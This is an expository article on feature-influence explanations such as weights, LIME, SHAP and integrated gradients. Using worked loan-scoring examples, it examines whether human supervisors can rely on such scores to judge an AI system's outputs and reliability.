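# Feature-Influence Explanations and Whether People Can Judge an AI System by Them

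## What a supervisor sees and what they are meant to conclude from it

A feature-influence explanation gives each input to an AI system a number for how much it mattered to the system's output. When a bank's scoring model turns down a loan application, a chart beside the result might show that missed payments counted for a lot and income for very little. People deciding whether to rely on the system compare these numbers with their own idea of what should matter, and judge from that whether the system is any good. Their conclusion depends on several assumptions, each of which could be false.

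The agent is the AI system under supervision, whether it makes single predictions or acts over many steps. The supervisor is the person who must decide whether to accept, correct or stop what the agent does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes that job as monitoring the system's operation and output and intervening when the risks call for it. It adds that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. Feature-influence explanations are meant to supply that understanding. A feature is any input that receives a score, such as income, a region of an image or a passage of text.

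### A loan application

A hypothetical lender uses an agent that scores applications on three features: yearly income, missed payments over the past two years, and years at the current address. Every applicant starts with 41 points. The agent adds half a point per thousand of income, subtracts five points per missed payment, and adds one and a half points per year at the address. An application needs 55 points to pass. The supervisor is a loan officer who reviews the results and can overturn them.

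The average applicant gets 68 points. The applicant now on the officer's screen gets 47 and fails.

| Feature | Weight | Average applicant | This applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | +0.5 | 40 | 46 | +3 |
| Missed payments | −5 | 1 | 4 | −15 |
| Years at address | +1.5 | 8 | 2 | −9 |

The table shows two kinds of influence score, the general term for a number measuring how much a feature mattered. A weight is the number by which the model multiplies a feature, and it is the same for every applicant. An attribution applies to a single output. Here it is the weight times the difference between this applicant's value for the feature and the average applicant's. The average applicant serves as the baseline, the reference input for the comparison. The three attributions add up to −21, which is the drop from 68 to 47. Few agents in use are this transparent, and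 the methods described below aim to produce something like the last column for models whose internal workings nobody can read.

The officer also brings mental models to the screen, which are working ideas of how a task or an agent works that people use to predict and judge. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) note in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, that psychologists take such models to be partial abstractions that rely on the concepts of a field. The officer's model of lending might be that missed payments are a bad sign, income matters a good deal and the address hardly matters. The officer's model of the agent is much less detailed, and the display is supposed to fill it in.

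### Three ways of showing the scores

The most direct display is a bar chart with one bar per feature. The length of each bar shows the size of the score, and its colour or side shows the direction. Our applicant's chart would have a long bar against them for missed payments, a medium one against them for their address and a short one in their favour for income. A chart can show every score when there are three features, but not when there are thousands. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand an explanation that long. When they asked people to compare two text classifiers, they cut each explanation to six words. The chart a supervisor sees therefore usually shows only some of the features.

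A heatmap shows the scores on the input itself, by colouring words in a document or highlighting regions of a picture. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues used for images, software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, displays the patches that count towards a given answer and greys out the rest. The patches are chosen to make sense to the viewer, and the agent may compute with something quite different, which limits what a heatmap can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No choice of patches can show the tone's influence, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

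Reason codes are the shortest of the three, and the idea behind them is the oldest. They are phrases naming the factors that counted most, and American lenders send them to applicants they turn down. The sample forms in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the US, include "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", "Length of residence" and an entry for delinquent credit obligations. These are close to our three features. The CFPB's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually scored. It also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it lets the lender leave out how or why a factor hurt the applicant.

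The phrases are still based on influence scores. Under one method the CFPB accepts, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. In the loan example, those are missed payments (15 points below) and length of residence (9 points below). Income is left out because it was above average. Another accepted method uses applicants who only just passed as the baseline, and it may give different reasons for the same person. Someone who reads only the codes can't tell which baseline the lender used, or that missed payments counted against the applicant nearly twice as much as length of residence.

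### One output or the whole agent

The attributions in the table explain one output, while the weights explain the whole model. In a model that only multiplies and adds, it is easy to get from one to the other. In a more complicated agent, a feature can matter a great deal overall but not at all in the case at hand, or the reverse, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn. They addressed this by showing the user a small set of single-case explanations, chosen by an algorithm to cover the important features without much repetition. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise treats explanations of single predictions as a way to build a picture of the whole model.

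The supervisor's judgement can also be about a single output or about the agent as a whole. The officer may want to know whether this rejection is right. The officer, or more likely someone above them, may instead want to know whether the agent is reliable, meaning that its outputs are dependably right across the cases it will handle in use, including cases unlike those its developers tested it on. Ribeiro and colleagues call these "trusting a prediction" and "trusting a model". Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction in organisational terms, between real-time oversight, where someone corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm, and systemic oversight, where someone watches the agent over many cases and retrains or redesigns it.

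The same explanation can support opposite answers about whether an output is correct and whether to trust the system. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an image classifier on a picture that contained an acoustic guitar, and its top answer was "electric guitar". The explanation highlighted the fretboard, which the two instruments share. They took this as a reason to trust the classifier more, since the mistake was a sensible one. In their text example, the explanation gave a reason to distrust a classifier that was usually right. The classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing, so a supervisor who checked outputs one at a time would have found nearly all of them correct. But the explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred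 in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. It was a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general.

### Where the practice came from

Statisticians were reading models this way long before explainable AI. A regression coefficient is a weight, and an analyst who finds one with the wrong sign suspects a problem with the model. Mueller and colleagues remark that a decision maker who relies on logistic regression can understand it, and can persuade executives to approve it because it "seems reasonable and fair". They say this is no longer possible with deep neural networks.

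The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with rules taken from human specialists, instead explained their advice by showing the rules behind it. Mycin, which advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, displayed its rules in readable English. One said roughly that an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. Mycin could show this rule but had no information about why living there should matter. An influence score likewise names a factor without giving grounds for it. Doctors still wanted explanations. In a ranking of fifteen abilities wanted in medical diagnostic systems, cited by Mueller and colleagues, explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. According to their review, interest in explanation faded along with expert systems, and roughly two decades passed with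 little new research before machine learning revived the subject.

Two methods then set the pattern for influence scores. LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) fits a simple weighted model to the agent's behaviour around a single input. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the features. Both work on agents that are otherwise opaque.

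The LIME paper is explicit that the supervisor should check the scores against what they already know. In its opening illustration, a model predicts flu, and the display lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can use prior knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the same comparison to help people choose between models, repair bad ones and see why a model did not deserve trust. Lundberg and Lee say less about the person reading the explanation. They write that being able to interpret a model's output correctly produces "appropriate user trust", shows how to improve the model and helps people understand the process it models. An explanation that made people trust every output would not produce appropriate trust, because it would lead to overreliance, the acceptance of wrong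 outputs.

European law now relies on the same idea. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers interpret the output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples, lists a creditworthiness score built on payment behaviour and income as high-risk, so the rules for such systems would cover our loan officer once they take effect. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives that date as 2 December 2027.

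### The inference, premise by premise

Suppose the officer sees that the address lowered this applicant's score by nine points, thinks that absurd, and concludes that the rejection is unsafe or that the agent is badly built. Either conclusion follows only if five things are true.

1. The scores measure influence. The −9 has to stand for some definite way in which the output depends on the address. There are several candidates, and they can give different numbers. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up the output satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, but as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof leaves open how to value the output when only some of the features are known, and that choice affects the scores.

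2. That influence reflects the decision process. This is the requirement of faithfulness, which is how accurately the scores describe what drives the agent's output. In the loan example it holds by construction, because the attributions come straight from the formula. LIME and SHAP approximate an agent from outside, and an approximation can be wrong while looking perfectly plausible to the person reading it.

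3. The supervisor understands the display. The officer has to know, for example, that −9 is relative to an average applicant, and that it is not a penalty which everyone with two years at an address would see under any baseline.

4. The supervisor has expectations in comparable terms. "The address hardly matters" is an opinion about lending. To set it against −9 the officer needs some idea of how many points would be reasonable, on the same scale and for this applicant. It also has to be an accurate account of what the officer really goes by.

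5. Agreement or disagreement between the scores and the expectations carries information about reliability. Strange-looking scores have to be more common when the agent is unreliable than when it is sound. That isn't guaranteed. Length of residence might predict repayment quite well for reasons the officer has never thought of, and the CFPB allows for such cases when it tells lenders to disclose a true reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its bearing on creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. In the other direction, an agent could put missed payments first, as the officer expects, and still subtract far too many points for each one.

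A simulation that Ribeiro and colleagues ran on LIME before testing it on people shows how much depends on these premises. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy. Each simulated user then removed the marked features from the explanation and distrusted the prediction if it would have changed without them. (An officer who applied this rule to the address would add back nine points, get 56, which is a pass, and so distrust the rejection.) LIME's scores led the simulated users to the correct verdict more reliably than three rival methods did. But a verdict counted as correct if it matched whether the classifier's own output changed once the marked features were removed, regardless of whether the prediction was true.

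That experiment is a fair test of whether the scores track the classifier. But it assumes that the simulated users read every explanation perfectly and knew which features to distrust, and it defines a prediction as bad if it depends on a distrusted feature. None of this is safe to assume about a loan officer. Each premise can fail separately, so the next sections test them in turn, starting with what the scores measure.

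## Influence and the different quantities a score can measure

The first premise is that the scores measure influence. Designers of these displays can choose from at least seven quantities, each of which could reasonably be called "how much it mattered". Even when calculated correctly, the seven can rank the same features differently, and a feature that matters by one measure may not matter at all by another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that sorts the methods by their mathematical assumptions, concludes that every method makes some. A paper that presents attributions without stating the choices behind them "has reported an underdetermined quantity".

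In the formulas below, f represents the agent as a function that turns features into an output. Feature i has the value xᵢ in the case under review and bᵢ in the baseline.

### Weights and baselines

A second hypothetical lender uses the same three features as the first, on a different scale:

score = 0.5 × income (in tens of thousands) − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

This time the applicant is a good one, with an income of 40,000, no missed payments and ten years at the address, written as (4, 0, 10). This applicant scores 3.0, and the average applicant, (3, 1, 8), scores 1.5.

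The simplest quantity is the weight, wᵢ, which is how far the score moves when a feature goes up by one unit. Going by the size of the weights, missed payments matter most and the address least. But that order depends on the units. If the lender records income in thousands, the weight on income drops from 0.5 to 0.05, below the address's 0.1, although every applicant's score stays the same.

The first lender's attributions avoid this problem, because multiplying the weight by the distance from a baseline gets rid of the units:

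attribution = wᵢ × (xᵢ − bᵢ)

Such scores divide up the gap between the case and the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

| Feature | Weight | Attribution against the average applicant | Attribution against zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Years at address | +0.1 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Total | | +1.5 | +3.0 |

Missed payments go from first place to last. The clean record is the main reason this applicant scores higher than the average applicant. It contributes nothing when the baseline is zero, because that baseline has a clean record too. Both columns are correct, but they explain different gaps. A loan officer would probably not want to know how this applicant differs from someone with no income and no time at any address. Yet zero is the default in many implementations and often a bad choice, according to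 *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In a photograph, zero means black, so a dark region can get almost no credit even if the agent relies on its darkness.

What a baseline of zero means also depends on how the lender codes its records. Suppose the lender stores the number of payments made on time out of the last 24. The applicant has 24, the average applicant has 23, the weight becomes +0.8, and a constant of −19.2 keeps all the scores the same. Payment history still contributes 0.8 against the average applicant, but it now contributes 19.2 against zero, far more than any other feature. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) formally require that a feature's attribution not depend on its units or zero point. For example, it should not matter whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Weight times distance meets this requirement if the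 baseline is recoded along with the feature, but using zero both before and after recoding changes the comparison.

Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. For a rejected applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get a score of zero, and the explanation focuses on what the applicant can change. That seems sensible for the applicant but bad for the supervisor, because if age were causing the rejections, this baseline would hide it.

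Even when everyone accepts the baseline, two features with the same weight and the same value in a given case can get different attributions because their averages differ. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a defect. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree. They argue that the value further from its average moves the output further from the average output, so it should get more credit. They are right about what the number means. But an officer who thinks two features should count equally can't look for bars of equal length on the chart to check that the agent treats them equally.

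### When features depend on each other

In the loan formula, an extra 10,000 of income adds half a point whatever else is true of the applicant. In most agents, though, the effect of one feature depends on another, and the candidate quantities then differ. Two small agents illustrate this. Let x₁ be 1 if the applicant has proof of income and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if they have a guarantor and 0 otherwise. The AND agent approves only applicants who have both, so f = x₁x₂. The OR agent approves anyone who has at least one, so f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The applicant has both, (1, 1), and the baseline has neither, (0, 0), so each agent outputs 1 for the applicant and 0 for the baseline.

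The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one feature at the case in question:

gradient = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x

For the AND agent, the slope along x₁ equals x₂, which is 1, and for the OR agent it is 1 − x₂, which is 0. (Treating yes-or-no features as continuous is a little artificial, but the formulas allow it.) In the loan formula, the gradient is the weight. However, slopes describe only tiny changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives an example with a single feature, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the curve flattens along the way, and its slope at 1 is only 0.034. A gradient display at that point would make the function's only feature look nearly irrelevant.

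Change on removal avoids that by making the whole change at once. It resets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and measures the drop:

removal score = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ reset to bᵢ)

Under AND, removing either document loses the approval, so each scores 1. Under OR, the other document is still enough, so each scores 0. These are correct answers to the practical question of what removing one document would do, but they look odd on a chart. The AND scores add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1. The OR scores add up to 0, so an officer would see an approval for which no feature seemed to matter.

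The Shapley value, which SHAP is built on, handles this by averaging. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. Then repeat this for every possible order and take each feature's average:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S is a set of features already switched on, v(S) is the output with only those features on, and the sum runs over every S that leaves out feature i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Under AND, the first document switched on changes nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets ½ on average. Under OR, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets ½.

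*WeightedSHAP* (2022) explains how these two scores are related. Removal measures only the effect of adding a feature last, after all the others, while the Shapley value is the plain average of its effects over all the steps at which it could be added. Averaging makes the scores add up, but it hides whether the features combine by AND or OR. Suppose the officer finds out that the guarantor's signature is forged. The approval would still stand under OR but not under AND, yet the Shapley chart is the same for both.

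Integrated gradients splits the same total by moving all the features together, in a straight line from baseline to case, and adding up the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

The slope grows from 0 to 1 along the line under AND and shrinks from 1 to 0 under OR, so it averages ½ in both cases. This method recovers the full 0.993 on the flattening curve.

LIME gets its simple weighted formula, g, by switching random subsets of the features off and fitting g to the agent's outputs:

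choose g to minimise Σ π(z) × [ f(x_z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Each z lists which features are on, and x_z is the corresponding input. The function π defines "local" by giving more weight to inputs close to the original, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the formula short. The weights in g are the scores. Leaving the penalty aside, if all four combinations of documents count equally, both agents get ½ and ½. If each missing document halves a combination's weight, AND gets ⅔ and ⅔ while OR gets ⅓ and ⅓. As the neighbourhood narrows further, the scores approach those for removal. The choice of π therefore determines whether the officer can tell these agents apart. With one particular π, the fit computes Shapley values, which is how the KernelSHAP version of SHAP works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that LIME uses a different π by default.

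| Quantity | What it tells the supervisor | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Whether a slight change in the feature would move the output | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Change on removal | Whether the output would differ if this feature alone were at its baseline value | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, weight halved per missing feature | Which simple formula best imitates the agent near this case | ⅔, ⅔ | ⅓, ⅓ |
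| Shapley value | The feature's share of the gap from the baseline, averaged over all orders of adding features | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Integrated gradients | The feature's share of the gap when all features move together | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

The scores also depend on the baseline. For the AND agent, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* replaces the baseline (0, 0) with (1, 0), an applicant who already has proof of income. The integrated gradients scores for the same applicant then change from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1.

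### What the Shapley axioms settle

The Shapley value owes much of its standing to a theorem. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley was looking for a fair way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game, and he showed that only one rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms. In terms of features they are:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole gap between the output and the baseline output.
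- Symmetry: two features get the same score if they make the same difference in every combination.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference in any combination gets zero.
- Linearity: if an agent's output is the sum of two models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs.

All four axioms sound reasonable, and efficiency is convenient for a chart because the bars add up to the gap. But efficiency and symmetry together force the same scores on AND and OR. Under each rule the gap is 1 and the documents are interchangeable, so each document must get ½. No method that obeys those two axioms can show the officer whether an approval would still stand without one of the documents. *WeightedSHAP* argues more generally that the economic reasoning behind the axioms doesn't carry over intuitively to attribution.

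The theorem also leaves the choice of v open, which weakens the uniqueness result. Sundararajan and Najmi call the result "meaningless" because they found that different choices give such different scores. They also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem, which had dropped the symmetry condition as redundant. A method that always adds the features in one fixed order meets the remaining conditions, yet for an agent that multiplies three features, it can give nearly all the credit to the last one added.

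With continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi show which extra conditions leave only one. Besides their rule about units, single-baseline Shapley values require monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature must not lower its score. Integrated gradients requires proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the features, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

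A supervisor is unlikely to have a view on those axioms, so here is a more practical case. A lender caps each loan at the smaller of two limits. For one applicant the limits are 5 and 1, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the limit of 1, which sets the cap. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because raising either limit alone from zero leaves the cap at zero. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function and see no obvious winner. (They print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, which don't follow from their own definition.) Integrated gradients seems the better choice here for an officer who wants to know which limit to query, but that depends on the officer's purpose, which no theorem could have supplied.

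### An input the agent never uses

So far, switching a feature off has meant giving it one fixed baseline value. SHAP usually averages over many cases instead, so someone has to choose the cases. The choice matters whenever features are correlated in the data, as income and debt are.

The smallest example comes from Janzing and colleagues. An agent has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, but uses only the first, so its output is f = x₁. In the data, x₂ is always a copy of x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The inputs could be the same default flag bought from two credit bureaus. The case to explain is (1, 1). Its output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the explanation must divide the difference of ½ between the two inputs.

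Marginal Shapley values keep the known features at the applicant's values and fill in the rest from the data at large, regardless of whether the combination makes sense:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional Shapley values fill in the rest only from people who match the applicant on the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, neither flag known | ½ | ½ |
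| Expected output, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only x₂ known | ½ | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | ½ | ¼ |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | ¼ |

The methods give different results in the third row. Someone who knows only x₂ can work out x₁ and therefore the output, so the conditional method gives x₂ credit. Averaged over the two orders, that credit is ½ × (½ + 0) = ¼, even though the agent never uses x₂. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v, and knowing x₂ changes the conditional v. A supervisor who has heard that SHAP gives zero to irrelevant features would probably take "irrelevant" to mean "not used by the agent", and in that sense the claim is false here.

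Janzing and colleagues regard the conditional version as a mistake. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding things in the world. The way to measure an input's effect is therefore to set that input and leave the others undisturbed, which is exactly what the marginal formula computes. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used marginal ones only as an easier approximation. On Janzing and colleagues' view, the marginal values are the right measure, and bringing them closer to the conditional values would make them worse.

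Conditional values also have a practical problem with unique feature values. If nobody else in the data has the applicant's exact income, matching on income leaves only the applicant. The same happens with any other feature whose value is unique to the applicant. Whichever of these features comes first in the order then gets all the credit, so they all end up with equal scores no matter what the agent does. Sundararajan and Najmi produced this result by adding a tiny amount of noise to the records of 442 diabetes patients. Even without the noise, the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the seven of ten features that their linear model ignored. Matching on similar values instead of identical ones helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how similar the values should be.

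The marginal method has the opposite weakness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the method evaluates the agent on inputs unlike anything in the data. In the copied-flag example, it needs outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Suppose training had left the agent with a quirk, so that f = x₁ + 10 × x₁ × (1 − x₂). This still equals x₁ for every real applicant, but the output at (1, 0) is 11. The marginal scores for the same case become 3 and −2.5, while the conditional scores are still ¼ and ¼. The marginal scores look absurd as an explanation of this applicant's output, but they reveal a fault that would appear if the two bureaus disagreed. A supervisor worried about unfamiliar cases might want to know about it.

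Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. Marginal values are true to the model because they describe what this agent does with its inputs, while conditional values are true to the data because they spread credit over everything that carries the same information.

To show that lending calls for the marginal version, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, reset up to ten of them to the average in that order, and tracked the predicted risk, which fell far more under the marginal ranking. The experiment illustrates the definition more than it tests it, because this result was nearly guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley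 value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that resetting the feature produces.

Their case for conditional values comes from biology. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a type of regression that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the true 40 than ranking by marginal values. A researcher deciding which genes to study next wants to find those that affect the response, whether or not the regression picked them.

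A supervisor's position is usually closer to the lender's than to the biologist's, because the supervisor has to judge the agent itself. Chen and colleagues also think that being true to the model suits most uses of explainable AI, but there is at least one important exception. When they predicted deaths among 25,535 participants in a US health survey, the conditional method gave body mass index a substantial score even though their model didn't include it, because it is correlated with waist size and other features that were included. They suggest using this behaviour to find out whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the same behaviour a danger, since an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses a forbidden feature. Both are right, and whether the score helps or misleads an auditor depends on whether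 they know which method produced it.

It isn't safe to assume that people know whether a score uses conditional or marginal Shapley values, because papers and tools differ on which to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard in the field. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), published seven months later, reports that recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, default to the marginal version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends marginal values for tabular data, with a discussion of conditional ones where features are related by construction. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) favours replacing both with newer definitions of v that explicitly include the dependence between features.

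There are more than two options in practice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants of the Shapley value in a study with fraud analysts. The variants differ only in what replaces a missing feature. Some use a fixed baseline of zero or the mean. One draws values evenly from the whole possible range, whether or not real cases look like that. Another draws only from cases that received a particular kind of output, which resembles the CFPB's option of comparing a rejected applicant with those who only just passed.

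### What a score of zero rules out

Supervisors may care most about scores of zero, because a zero seems to show that a feature played no part. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) examines when a feature counts as irrelevant and finds several definitions that agree only under special conditions.

A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the agent's output. A zero on a chart usually supports only a much weaker claim. The gradient for the OR agent is zero at (1, 1), but the agent uses both documents. In the loan table, missed payments score zero when compared with a clean record, although they have the largest weight in the formula.

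Statistical irrelevance concerns the data and the outcome, such as whether people repay. A feature may carry no information about the outcome by itself, or none beyond what the other features already provide. A feature can be irrelevant in the first sense but not the second. If the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads, neither flip alone carries any information about it, but the two together determine it. Under a related definition, based on prediction error, a feature is irrelevant if the best model without it does as well as the best model with it. The flag x₁ in the copied-flag example is irrelevant by that standard because a lender could drop it and train a new agent on x₂, even though the existing agent depends only on x₁.

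A feature is causally irrelevant if changing it in the world would leave the outcome unchanged. The attributions described here don't measure this, since they concern the agent's output. A large score for years at an address doesn't mean that staying there longer makes anyone more likely to repay. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this kind of reading among errors that have appeared in published applied papers. Another is treating an attribution as the change in output per extra unit of the feature, which confuses it with a weight.

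These distinctions matter for fairness. Raskutti and colleagues show that common fairness criteria amount to different claims of irrelevance. Demographic parity requires the agent's outputs to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as age. A score of zero for age means, at most, that the agent doesn't use age as an input, so an officer can't conclude from it that the agent treats age groups alike. The agent can still give older applicants higher scores on average if they have lived at their addresses for longer.

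### What the supervisor would need to know

The survey's remedy is a checklist of ten items to report with any attribution. Seven of them pin down the quantity:

1. the model and the exact output under explanation, for example a probability or a raw score
2. what counts as a feature, and any rescaling or trimming before display
3. the baseline
4. how the method represents a missing feature
5. the path or sampling scheme
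6. which axioms hold
7. how much error the approximation adds

The other three items concern evidence that the scores are reliable enough for how they are used: a basic check that the scores depend on the model, a measure of their accuracy or stability, and a list of known ways the method can fail in that setting. The survey proposes all ten items to researchers. None of them appears on a plain chart of feature names and bars.

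One of its worked examples is a credit-risk model with 14 features. The report specifies marginal Shapley values, computed exactly, with 1,000 reference cases drawn from the training data. It also notes that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores may understate their joint effect. An officer with that note could at least tell what a bar for income measures. Without it, an officer who sees two displays differ can't tell whether to question the agent or the chart, because the displays may be measuring different things.

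## Faithfulness and whether the scores reflect the decision process

An officer who knows which quantity a chart shows still needs to know how it relates to the agent's decision. Scores can reflect a decision process in three ways. They can correctly summarise the agent's outputs, for example by dividing up the gap between this applicant and the average one. They can predict what the agent would output if a feature changed. Or they can describe the steps the agent takes to reach its output.

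A chart can succeed at one of these and fail at another. The OR agent's Shapley scores of ½ and ½ divide up its approval correctly, but they don't show that it would still approve with only one of the documents. Or suppose a lender replaced its formula with a table listing the score that the formula gives each possible applicant. No output would change, so every attribution would stay the same and every prediction about changed inputs would still hold, even though the new agent would look up its answers instead of multiplying inputs by weights.

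People use the word faithfulness for all three. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process. They add that researchers have no standard account of what that process is, so they tend to use a different test in each paper. They contrast faithfulness with plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

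Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation isn't enough either. They imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Readers would trust the sensible-looking maps and make good decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. An officer whose only job was to catch wrong outputs might be happy with that display, but it would be useless for finding out whether the agent relies on the applicant's address.

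### What a linear model's weights leave out

The first lender's formula is faithful by any of these standards, since the agent only multiplies and adds. But the formula doesn't show why each feature has its weight, which matters once an officer compares the weights with ideas about lending.

Correlated features are one problem. If a lender buys the default flag from two bureaus, subtracting ten points for the first copy only, ten for the second only, or five for each gives every applicant the same score. All three formulas fit the data equally well, so a weight of zero on one copy doesn't mean that it carries no information about repayment.

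Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stay the same when the lender retrains it, and order every feature without ties. The core of the theorem has been verified with the proof checker Lean. Training from different random starts can produce two models that predict about equally well, one relying more on income and the other on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and second for the other, so a ranking that stays the same must either tie the two features or misdescribe one of the models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. Simple models can have the same problem. Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes weights towards zero, can give all the weight to one of two correlated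 features.

Their remedy is to train 25 or more models, average the scores and report ties. This shows the lender which features the data can't separate, but the average scores describe a collection of models, not the one that turned the applicant down. An officer who supervises a single fixed agent can accept its weights as a description of that agent, even if retraining might have produced different ones. But the weights are misleading if the officer treats them as evidence of what matters for repayment, or assumes that a change in them between two versions of the agent means a change in how well it works.

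A feature can also stand in for something the lender never recorded. Suppose time at an address has no effect on repayment, while each year in the same job is worth two points. Suppose too that, among applicants with the same income and payment record, each extra year at an address goes with an extra 0.75 years in the job. A regression that includes time at the address but not time in the job will give the address 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points a year, which is the weight in the first lender's formula. The officer who thinks an address can't affect repayment is right, but the weight isn't a mistake, because it helps the agent predict repayment as long as people who stay at an address also tend to stay in a job.

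### Rudin's case for transparent models

A linear model's arithmetic, at least, is fully visible. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making such decisions should use models they can follow directly, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates most of the first one's behaviour. A perfect imitation could replace the original, but one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

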